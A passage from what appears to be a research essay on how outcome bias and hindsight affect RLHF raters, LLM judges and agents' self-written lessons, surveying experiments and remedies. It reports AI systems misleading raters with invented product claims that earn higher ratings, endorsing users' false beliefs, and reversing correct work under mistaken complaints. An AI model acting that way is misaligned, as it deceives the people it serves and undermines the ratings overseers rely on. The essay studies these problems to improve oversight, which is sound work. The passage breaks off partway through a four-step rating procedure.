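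A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while a version given exactly what the rater would believe on seeing each log found it in three. In practice, nobody knows raters' beliefs that precisely. Even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough, because if two courses of events look identical to the rater, the developer can't tell from the ratings which one the rater would prefer.

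This is a theoretical result about idealised raters who make consistent estimates, and Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause at least as much trouble. Waiting for later consequences would help in the first example, because an owner who tries to open the reporting tool the next morning will discover the failure, whatever the log showed.

### What the rater thinks the agent can do

A rater who judges before the result is known also has to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but terrible for one who sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that the regret formula leaves out the rater's prediction, because it assumes the agent will make the best choices from then on. In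 their version, the rater judges each action by how well it would turn out given what the rater believes the agent will do next.

They tested the effect of wrong beliefs on a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that cost 200. The agent made some of its moves at random, and simulated raters gave preferences based on an assumed share of random moves. The table gives the average score of the trained agent, with the best result in each column in bold:

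| Random moves assumed by the rater | Actual: none | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent made 10 per cent of its moves at random, raters who assumed it was perfect produced a better result than raters with correct beliefs. Assuming perfection did the most harm with the more error-prone agents, which learned to walk too close to the cliffs, but it lowered their results by only about a point or less.

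Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Some participants first watched a self-driving car handle traffic well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched no video. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had watched no video. The evidence is modest because the analysis covered 138 people and used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

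A preference for caution isn't necessarily a bias here. If the car really drifts across lanes, people should prefer that it drive more slowly. But a single video, or an agent's confident account of its own skill, can mislead raters about what the agent can do.

### Luck and false beliefs

The psychology experiments seem to favor developers hiding results from raters, and the shopping experiments seem to favor revealing them, because the raters started with different information. Baron and Hershey's raters already had the relevant facts, so the result only showed them how chance turned out. The shoppers had almost none of the facts. Whether the television had 8K was settled before the conversation began, and the chatbot usually had the answer in its table. The result therefore gave the shoppers what Baron and Hershey call actor information, meaning facts that were available to the decision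 maker but not to the rater.

When raters judge before the result is known, a model can influence their ratings through what it makes them believe. This is more dangerous in training than outcome bias, which lets luck affect ratings, because a chatbot can't improve its luck by choosing different words. It can make a customer more optimistic, and every round of training on immediate ratings rewards it for doing so. Outcome bias can also cause harm, since comparisons of results can teach a model to take gambles that usually succeed.

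A result can correct a false belief and still be an unfair grade. Return to the $1,010 television with no resolution listed, and suppose half of all such televisions turn out to have 8K. Another, for $1,438, certainly has it. One chatbot falsely claims that the cheap one is listed as 8K, and its customer buys it. An honest one explains that the resolution isn't listed, and its customer buys the dearer one. These are the true utility scores:

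| Advice | Cheap television has 8K | Cheap television lacks 8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, customer buys the cheap one | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest answer, customer buys the dearer one | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

In both columns, the result shows what kind of television it is, but in the first column the result also makes the invented claim look like better advice than the honest answer. Averaged over many purchases, the scores favour honesty by a wide margin. But a rater who saw one purchase from each chatbot and picked the better result would prefer the false claim half the time.

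Showing the rater the chatbot's table would expose the false claim in both columns, without revealing how either purchase turned out.

Results can also be slow to correct a false belief. If an assistant persuades the shop's owner that untested database changes never fail, the belief will seem to be confirmed by the 19 jobs in 20 where the change works.

People may not change their minds even after a bad result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. In about 50 other cases, people appeared to act on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the AI had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most kept their beliefs. They would probably have rated the AI as wrongly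 in hindsight as they would have before acting.

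## Whether models judge and learn by results themselves

A language model played the customers in the shopping experiments. Developers now give models much of the rating work that people used to do. If models also rate decisions by their results, replacing human raters with models won't keep luck out of the grades. An agent can also learn from luck without a rater, by writing notes on its past jobs and reading them before the next one.

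### Models as judges of people's decisions

Researchers can test a model for hindsight bias by asking it for an estimate with and without showing it the true answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) treats a shift towards the true answer as a sign of the bias.

Models are easier to test than people in one way, because a model can rate each version of a case in a fresh session, whereas many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier rating. But it is harder to find a real event whose outcome isn't in the model's training text. Fischhoff could choose a war that his students had probably never heard of, but a model's training text may include several accounts of it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a 2020 headline about a loan to Kodak. A model's forecast from that headline probably reflects later reports, in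 its training text, that the share price jumped. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented cases.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One concerned hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reports that the models showed much larger effects than people did. All four models are several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

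Nakayashiki also cites newer work on medical cases by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgments shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline. Whether such a shift is reasonable depends on the question. If a doctor saw a patient on Monday, a later scan is good evidence of what was wrong with the patient that day, but not of what the doctor should have concluded without it.

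*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, but not for hindsight or outcome bias.

The text a model reads can also contain hindsight. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, asked four small open models to diagnose 1,053 emergency patients by ranking 50 groups of conditions. The models' first choice was right in 25.4 per cent of cases when they read a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, and in 39.7 per cent when they read a summary that another model had written from notes made after the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts left the gap about as wide, because other words still indicated the diagnosis. For example, "melena", meaning black stools, points to bleeding in the gut.

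Some of those symptoms may have been known on arrival. The hospital data contained no doctor's notes from then, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Still, a developer who deletes the result from an agent's log before a model rates it may leave similar clues to that result, especially if the agent wrote its report after the job had failed.

### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

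A judge that goes by results should also overrate bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), using an existing set of 500 maths and science questions. Each question came with two responses that reached the right answer, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had then rewritten the clearer one so that its reasoning no longer made sense. In a typical flaw of this kind, a response correctly states that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 but explains that this is because 3.8 has fewer digits.

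A judge that preferred the clear response should switch to the clumsy but sound one once the clear one is broken. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its verdict in 38 per cent of cases. It changed 3 per cent of its verdicts when it simply got the same question again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted this to allow for chance, leaving 35 overlooked flaws per 100. These are the figures for all the judges:

| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100, beyond chance |
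|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |
| Eight typed decision models | 1 to 12 |

Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes them much cheaper to use as judges.

The problem was severe in GPT-3.5 Turbo and is now small, although none of the 2026 judges did better than GPT-4o. But this test is easier than most grading, because the judge sees a sound solution to the same problem alongside the flawed one. Judges that read one solution at a time have done worse. Even the best of Zhang and colleagues' graders missed about four in ten of the mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer.

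In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to calling a judge biased because it misses a faulty step. They define a biased judge as one whose verdict changes with something irrelevant, such as an answer's length, while the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge that misses a faulty step has misjudged the quality, which they call an error of knowledge or reasoning.

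Whether the objection holds depends on why the judge missed the step. Suppose a judge catches one kind of faulty step in 75 of 100 solutions that end in the right answer. If it also catches 75 of 100 when the same step leads to a wrong answer, it is weak at checking algebra, and a more capable judge should do better. If it catches 95 of 100 when the answer is wrong, then it misses 20 mistakes it could have found because the final answer is right. That would be closer to outcome bias, and greater skill at algebra might not fix it. Lukassen and colleagues didn't include versions with wrong answers, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is correct.

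A policy trained on the judge's verdicts would get credit for faulty reasoning in both cases. Using several judges may help less than a developer would hope. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges tend to change their verdicts on the same questions, a pattern that held across all their tests, including those with irrelevant cues such as an emotional tone. When a change to the prompt altered one 2026 language model's verdict, it also altered a second model's 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the first model's verdict held.

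### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents store written lessons from past jobs and read them before starting new ones. ReasoningBank, a published method, gives the model one instruction for writing a lesson after a success and another after a failure. The second is to reflect on why the attempt failed and how to prevent the same failure in future. If the agent decided well but was unlucky, there may be nothing it should do differently.

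Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons lead agents to abandon good decisions. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting a shop's nightly sales records, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log covered each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool had worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs (84 per cent) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60 per cent). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate by less than half a percentage point, and Nakayashiki chose the records so that no single result could change which tool was better.

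In the experiment, a model first read a scripted account of an agent's previous run and wrote a lesson from it. In the account, the agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki decided whether the run succeeded or hit a temporary error. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous run's result and one stored note, and named the tool it would use first. The note was either that lesson or, for comparison, the lesson written after the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool.

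Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers on one day in October 2026, after Nakayashiki had registered the analysis plan. The table shows how often they named the worse tool, in per cent:

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant fact | Unexplained order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, worked | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
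| Worse tool, worked | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.2 |

The failure and the lesson each had little effect alone. Models that read an irrelevant fact after the failure still picked the better tool 99.6 per cent of the time. Models that read the lesson after a run in which the better tool had worked named the worse one only 0.2 per cent of the time. When they read the lesson after the failure, they named the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. In the sample task, choosing the worse tool that often would lower the next run's success rate by about 2.8 percentage points (0.116 × 23.75).

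Nakayashiki can't tell whether the advice in the lesson caused this or whether it was enough for the model to read about the failure twice. A further test could replace the lesson with a bare statement that the run had failed. In three example lessons, the advice was to switch tools if a run hit an error, and the fresh session wrongly applied this advice to its first choice in a new run.

Reacting to the failure can be reasonable, because a tool that failed yesterday may still be broken today. In half the tasks, the log ruled this out with a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error. In the other tasks, a cautious agent might have had some reason to switch, although the lesson gave it no new facts. However, agents in the fresh sessions were told only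 that their notes came from earlier runs, so they could have mistaken the lesson for additional experience.

### Differences between models and instructions

The lesson's effect varied widely between models. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) always stayed with the better tool if the previous run had used it, whether they had read the lesson or the irrelevant fact. The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points), and clear for the other six.

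Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat one result as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one, which invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. These are the percentages naming the worse tool after an unlucky failure:

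| Model | Original lesson | Three added sentences | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

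Both changes helped on average, and the single instruction helped more. But Grok 4.7 did better with the added sentences than with the single instruction, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction drops the original's talk of failure and also offers the option to change nothing, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

The tasks also favoured these instructions, because the better tool stayed better whatever happened. An agent that has learned to say "nothing needs to change" might keep using a tool that really has broken, a possibility Nakayashiki didn't test.

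Checking the lessons for bad advice wouldn't reliably show which models were at risk of choosing the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned that tool in 67 per cent of its lessons from unlucky failures but never chose it. One of those lessons described the failure as "expected variance". Grok 4.7 never mentioned the worse tool in its lessons from unlucky failures, but chose it 10.5 per cent of the time after reading them.

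Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models named it in 0.4 per cent of runs with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant fact. This contrasts with Otto's view that dumb luck does the most damage. The flaw in the decision was easy to see here because the log showed that the other tool had worked far more often. Without the log, a lucky success might have more effect.

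The original instructions may also explain the difference. Only the failure instruction includes a request for a remedy, on the assumption that something went wrong. The scripts differed too, because the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

### Where the tendency comes from

Models may have learned from raters to react to results as people do, or they may equally have learned it from pretraining text. If the tendency comes from ratings, collecting them before raters know the result should reduce it. If it comes from pretraining, a model used as a judge could still be swayed by results even after the developer had removed all outcome bias from the human ratings.

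Models could plausibly learn to judge decisions by their results during pretraining. Much of the writing about decisions, from match reports to accident inquiries, is done after the result is known. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that models learn from these later accounts as well as from reports written at the time. A model trained on thousands of accounts in which somebody's mistake explains a failure could learn to look for a mistake whenever something fails.

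In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak and colleagues studied where models' cognitive biases come from more generally. They tried to separate the effects of pretraining, chance differences between training runs, and the data used for instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests by imitating sample answers. They measured a range of biases in each model and looked at which models had similar patterns. If models with the same pretraining resemble each other whatever their tuning data, pretraining is the likelier source. They concluded that pretraining was the primary cause and that chance added a small amount of variation.

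This is evidence against assuming that tuning creates such biases from nothing. It doesn't show whether tuning creates outcome bias, because imitating sample answers is different from training on raters' preferences. Raters who prefer the lucky job can add that preference directly to the training signal, as in the earlier example of a gamble that usually succeeds.

Models can also have biases that people don't. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models' advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a roommate, changed depending on whether "yes" or "no" meant taking action. The human participants showed no such effect. So even when a model's bias resembles a human one, it may have a different cause.

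The step graders described earlier show that training labels can greatly affect which mistakes a grader catches. Zhang and colleagues' grader trained on result-based labels missed nearly all the reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer, while the one trained on human labels found more than a third. Both started from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the gap. However, the two sets of labels covered different solutions, and the result-based labels came from repeated attempts by a model. The comparison therefore shows that a grader can learn to overlook bad reasoning from its labels, but it doesn't show that labels from human raters who know the result have this effect.

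The instructions matter too. In the lesson-writing experiment, replacing the original instructions cut the rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent without further training. The differences between models are harder to interpret because the models differ in both pretraining and tuning, and each read lessons it had written itself.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would vary only whether the raters knew the result. Researchers could take a set of agent jobs, such as changes to a shop's database, and write a good and a bad result for each. As in Baron and Hershey's studies, the raters would get all the relevant facts and odds. One group would see one of the two results for each job, chosen at random, and the other group would rate the same jobs without seeing a result.

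The researchers would then train two copies of one base model to predict the ratings, one copy for each group. Both copies would read the jobs with the endings included, so they would differ only in what their raters had known. Finally, each copy would score new jobs twice, once with each ending. Suppose the scores ran from 1 to 7 and came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Average score after a good ending minus score after a bad one |
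|---|---|
| Base model, prompted to give a score | 0.3 |
| Trained on ratings made without the result | 0.1 |
| Trained on ratings made with the result | 1.1 |

Pretraining would then account for a small bias of 0.3 points. Training on ratings made without the result would have removed most of it, and training on ratings made with the result would have more than tripled it. If both trained copies had instead ended up near 0.3, whether raters knew the result would have made little difference. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since chance differences between runs also affect a model's biases.

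They could then use each copy as the reward model for an agent and count how often the agent makes a backup before a risky change. This last step matters because a biased score may not change what an agent does. For instance, if bad luck lowers the scores of careful and careless jobs equally, the careful choice still scores higher on average.

Liang and colleagues came close to this design when they compared shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings with ones trained on hindsight ratings, but seeing the consequences also corrected the customers' false beliefs. Isolating the effect of luck would require raters who knew everything relevant about the televisions before they rated the advice.

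## How to get raters to grade the decision

Raters who know that the disk failed tend to mark the assistant down for it, but if they know too little, they may believe whatever the assistant reports. A good remedy has to stop luck from affecting the rating while still giving raters the facts they need. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on people judging other people.

### Hiding the result

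Hiding the result keeps luck out of the rating. In Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, it also seemed to make players respond more to what the helper had done.

Given the choice, raters will probably look at the result. In another version of the game, players could choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment. Nearly 90 per cent looked when it was free, and 30 per cent were willing to pay to look. Among outsiders with no money at stake on the roll, 55 per cent looked when it was free and 22 per cent were willing to pay.

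The result can also influence a rater indirectly, through a description written by someone who knows it. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, a paper on medical trials, gives the example of a committee that decides whether a patient has suffered a harmful event. The committee doesn't know which treatment the patient received, but the researcher who wrote the case description does, and may have emphasized or downplayed some details. An agent's closing report has the same weakness if the agent wrote it after the job failed, so raters should work from records made before the result, such as the log of commands.

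When an agent works on a long job, the output of each command in its log shows the rater how the previous decision turned out. A developer could instead reveal the log one decision at a time, so that the rater sees everything the agent had seen so far, rates its next action, and only then sees what the action did. This takes longer than reading a finished log and makes it harder to judge a plan whose steps only make sense together.

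The main drawback of hiding the result from raters is that they lose what Baron and Hershey call actor information, the facts that only the decision maker had. Suppose an assistant's log lists a backup as complete, but the backup file is empty. An owner who rates the job from the log will give it a high mark. If the disk later fails and the owner tries to restore the table, they will find the empty file, which the assistant could have noticed in a minute. The disk failure was bad luck, but it also revealed that the assistant had checked the backup carelessly.

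A developer can avoid this problem by showing the rater the backup file without mentioning the disk. But somebody has to know in advance that the file is worth looking at, and often people learn which facts matter only after a failure.

### Showing cases side by side

Seeing the same decision with two different endings helps people discount the result. When Kneer and Skoczeń had people judge a lucky and an unlucky farmer together, the effect of the flood on blame fell from d = 0.70 to 0.49, and its effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. The effects on judged probability and negligence became very small.

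In RLHF, however, a rater usually compares two attempts that differ in both choices and results. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested such a comparison in five experiments. One person had fair intentions but got a bad result, and another had selfish intentions but got a good one. Some participants evaluated one of them, and others evaluated both together.

People who saw both cases showed more outcome bias than people who saw only one, the opposite of what Sezer and colleagues expected. Those who saw one case gave less weight to the results and paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded or punished someone, and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with that person again. In another experiment, participants who recommended how to divide funds between investment managers were also less biased when they evaluated the managers separately.

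*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) had given good reason to expect the opposite. It found that evaluators rely less on group stereotypes, and more on individual performance, when they compare candidates directly. Comparing people may draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which would explain both findings. People's results are usually easier to compare than the care they took, so a comparison could weaken stereotypes and strengthen outcome bias.

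In their last experiment, Sezer and colleagues emphasised the intentions before people learned the results. This helped people who saw both cases overcome the bias, which suggests that the order of information matters as well as the number of cases.

Francesca Gino was one of the paper's four authors, and other researchers have questioned the data in some of her work. Her three co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for papers she co-authored, that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these five experiments.

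A developer who shows an owner both database jobs at closing time is using the arrangement that did worst in these experiments. Having the owner rate each job separately, or showing each job with both a good and a bad ending, would probably work better. The second option requires someone to write the other ending or run the job again. It can also mislead, because a rater who sees one success beside one failure may think they were equally likely. If the change fails one time in 20, the developer should tell the owner.

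### Telling raters to ignore the result

Warning raters not to count the result is easier than redesigning the task, but it usually has little effect. Many of Baron and Hershey's participants counted results even though they believed they shouldn't, and the judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood trial made almost no difference.

An instruction to ignore the result is worth including because it can stop raters from counting the result on purpose, and many of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that the result should count. But it gives raters no information about how likely the failure looked beforehand, and those who don't notice the result's influence won't try to correct for it. Asking for a written explanation doesn't solve this either, as van Sassen and colleagues found with medical supervisors.

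Auditing closely parallels the database jobs. An auditor who suspects an error in a company's accounts does extra tests, which usually take the audit over budget. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that evaluators rewarded staff for appropriate suspicion if the tests uncovered an error and penalised them if the accounts turned out to be correct. The researchers then tried noting in the budget file that the extra cost came from justified suspicion. Across three studies, the note did not make the evaluations depend less on the result. An assistant that spends two hours on a test and finds no fault could be penalised in the same way, even if it logs why the test was sensible.

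Giving raters the odds works better than warning them. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, the expert's testimony reduced the outcome's effect on blame more than showing raters both farmers did. But for most agent tasks, nobody knows the odds that precisely.

### Rewording the question and training raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (revised April 2026) tested whether developers can change what raters judge. Most of their experiments used the van delivery game. They tried to get people to base their choices more on partial return (the reward collected during a drive) or more on regret (how much reward the driver's decisions gave up).

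In the first experiment, raters saw each drive's partial return or regret beside it. Their choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. This shows that raters can change how they judge, but showing them regret isn't a practical method, because a developer who could already calculate it wouldn't need raters to find out what people want.

Changing the question is much easier. Three groups of nine people each saw a different question. The first saw the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", the second saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return, while the one about decision-making produced a small, non-significant shift towards regret.

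Training had a clearer effect, moving choices significantly towards both measures. The researchers taught people to calculate one of the measures, showed them how to use it to compare drives, and let them practise with feedback. Each group of ten people then compared 50 pairs of drives.

Real raters would have to apply such training to new kinds of work, so the researchers trained people on the van game and then tested them on a different game with a spaceship and different rewards. The training in partial return carried over, but the training in regret did not. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these people were tired. Untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret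 by intuition instead of calculation, but haven't tested this.

These are the results of all five experiments:

| What the researchers changed | Intended measure | People (changed group / control group) | Did choices move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Displayed the measure | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
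| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |

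Only the experiment with tunnels, which moved the van at random, separated the decision from luck. In the other games, regret was the same as the change in expected return. The training in regret taught people the formula for the change in expected return because it was simpler. Raters who learned that formula perfectly would still give credit for luck in a task that involved chance.

In the tunnel game, one group again saw the question about decision-making. Another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers chose to make people consider where the van ended up. Neither question moved choices significantly towards its intended measure. The second question moved them significantly towards regret instead. The question about decision-making was meant to move choices towards regret, but the share that regret predicted correctly fell slightly when people saw it.

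Groups this small can settle very little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' significance tests compared individual choices, but one person's choices aren't independent of each other, and in a group of nine, one unusual rater supplies a ninth of the data. With ten people per group and one score per person, an experiment needs a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting half a standard deviation, it needs about 64 people per group. The decision-making question may therefore give raters useful help in ignoring luck, or it may do nothing.

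Shifting raters' choices in the intended direction doesn't guarantee a better reward model either. Training people to use partial return in the same game made their choices fit that formula better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the problem described earlier, that different reward functions can fit the same comparisons of partial return.

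### Making raters answer for their judgments

Raters might also take more care if they are held accountable for their ratings. Process accountability means people have to justify how they reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means they are judged only on the result.

Early experiments favoured process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites worries that outcome accountability makes people cling to investments that have already lost money (Simonson and Staw, 1992) and think in simpler ways (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without explaining how to succeed.

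Chang and colleagues point out that such experiments mostly lasted a single session and used stable tasks in which chance played little part. They therefore ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The forecasters whose results appear below all took the same 90-minute course, which taught them techniques such as looking up how often similar events had happened before.

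The researchers then randomly assigned people to be scored on accuracy, on process, or equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful each person's written reasoning was.

Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 75 per cent scores 0.125 (0.25² + 0.25²) if the event happens and 1.125 (0.75² + 0.75²) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

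| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readers who changed their forecast after reading an explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6 |
| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9 |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2 |

Groups held accountable for accuracy, alone or together with process, made better forecasts than groups held accountable only for process. The difference between the accuracy and process groups was small (d = 0.23) but grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, the difference was even smaller and appeared mainly on later questions. Individuals held accountable for both did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

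People held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. Having to explain a judgment therefore helped readers more than it helped the person who made it.

The comparison somewhat favours scoring people on accuracy, because the researchers also used accuracy to compare the groups. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that better process guidelines might have changed the result, although they had tested theirs for several years, which is more than most organisations do.

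The study suggests having raters forecast the result and scoring those forecasts over many jobs. It doesn't support judging raters by whether their ratings match the result, since that would reward outcome bias. If a rater gives untested database changes a 5 per cent chance of failure and 20 in 100 fail, the rater needs better information about the odds. The results then help correct the rater's estimates without being used to grade any one decision. Chang and colleagues' forecasters got clear answers to many questions, so forecasting should work best for common tasks whose results arrive quickly.

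### Writing down the assessment first

Another remedy is to have raters estimate the risk before they learn the result. Kneer and Skoczeń tried this with 175 people, who estimated the chance of a flood, read how the farmer's story ended, and then estimated it again. Making the first estimate didn't significantly reduce the effect of the ending on any of the later judgments. The ending still had a medium effect on judgments of probability, negligence and blame, and a large effect on punishment. Asking other participants to imagine alternative endings helped only somewhat.

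A related method has worked much better for AI agents. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) studied what agents do when a user complains about finished work. Bui borrowed the method from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which recommends writing down what you believe, why, and how sure you are before you see how a decision turns out.

Suppose an agent's code passes all its tests, and the user replies that the code is wrong without saying what failed. In Bui's code-review experiments, such complaints lowered the agents' confidence in correct and incorrect work about equally. With the new method, before the agent reads the reply, it privately lists its main claims about the work, the evidence for each one and its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, the agent keeps the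 work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. The agent is more willing to change work it was unsure about.

Bui calls it a false reversal when an agent abandons correct work after a mistaken complaint. In the code reviews, five Gemini models did this for 12.2 per cent of the requirements that the code already met. With the list, the rate fell to 0.02 per cent, or one case in 6,130.

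Another experiment tested whether the timing of the list mattered. Each of the five models received 15 sound reports or calculations with a mistaken complaint, and five flawed ones with a valid correction:

| Method | False reversals (%) | Flawed work corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 54.7 | 96 |
| List written after the complaint | 45.3 | 96 |
| List written before the complaint | 12.0 | 92 |

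The same list helped far less when the agent wrote it after reading the complaint. Writing it before reading the complaint hardly affected valid corrections, which fell from 24 out of 25 to 23. The benefit came from the four weaker models. The strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, made no false reversals without the list and one with it.

In tests on four of the models, Bui also found that neither the list nor the rule for using it was enough alone. This may be why the first estimate did so little in the flood experiment. Participants made an estimate beforehand, but nothing required them to stick to it when they made the later judgments that the researchers measured.

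The method usually adds a model call to every turn, and it can make an agent stick to a bad guess. In some financial tasks, smaller models started with a wrong calculation, received a helpful hint and did worse because they stuck to their first answer. All the users were simulated, and their mistaken complaints were usually brief.

The mistaken complaints were false statements about the work, so they also differ from a chance result such as a disk failure, which really happens and may deserve some weight. Bui's agents were defending their own work, not grading someone else's as a rater does. The experiments are good evidence for recording an assessment early, but they don't show that doing so removes outcome bias.

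### Rating in two stages

Hiding the result can conceal facts, and revealing it lets luck into the rating. A developer can therefore collect one rating before the result and more information afterwards, and store them separately. A procedure based on the methods above would have four steps:

1. The rater reads the records up to the decision, along with the facts and tools the agent had, anything a reasonable search would have found, and the odds if they are known.
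2. The rater scores the quality of the decision and estimates the chance of each main result. The rater can't change these answers later.
3. The rater learns the result and records it separately, including the size of any loss.
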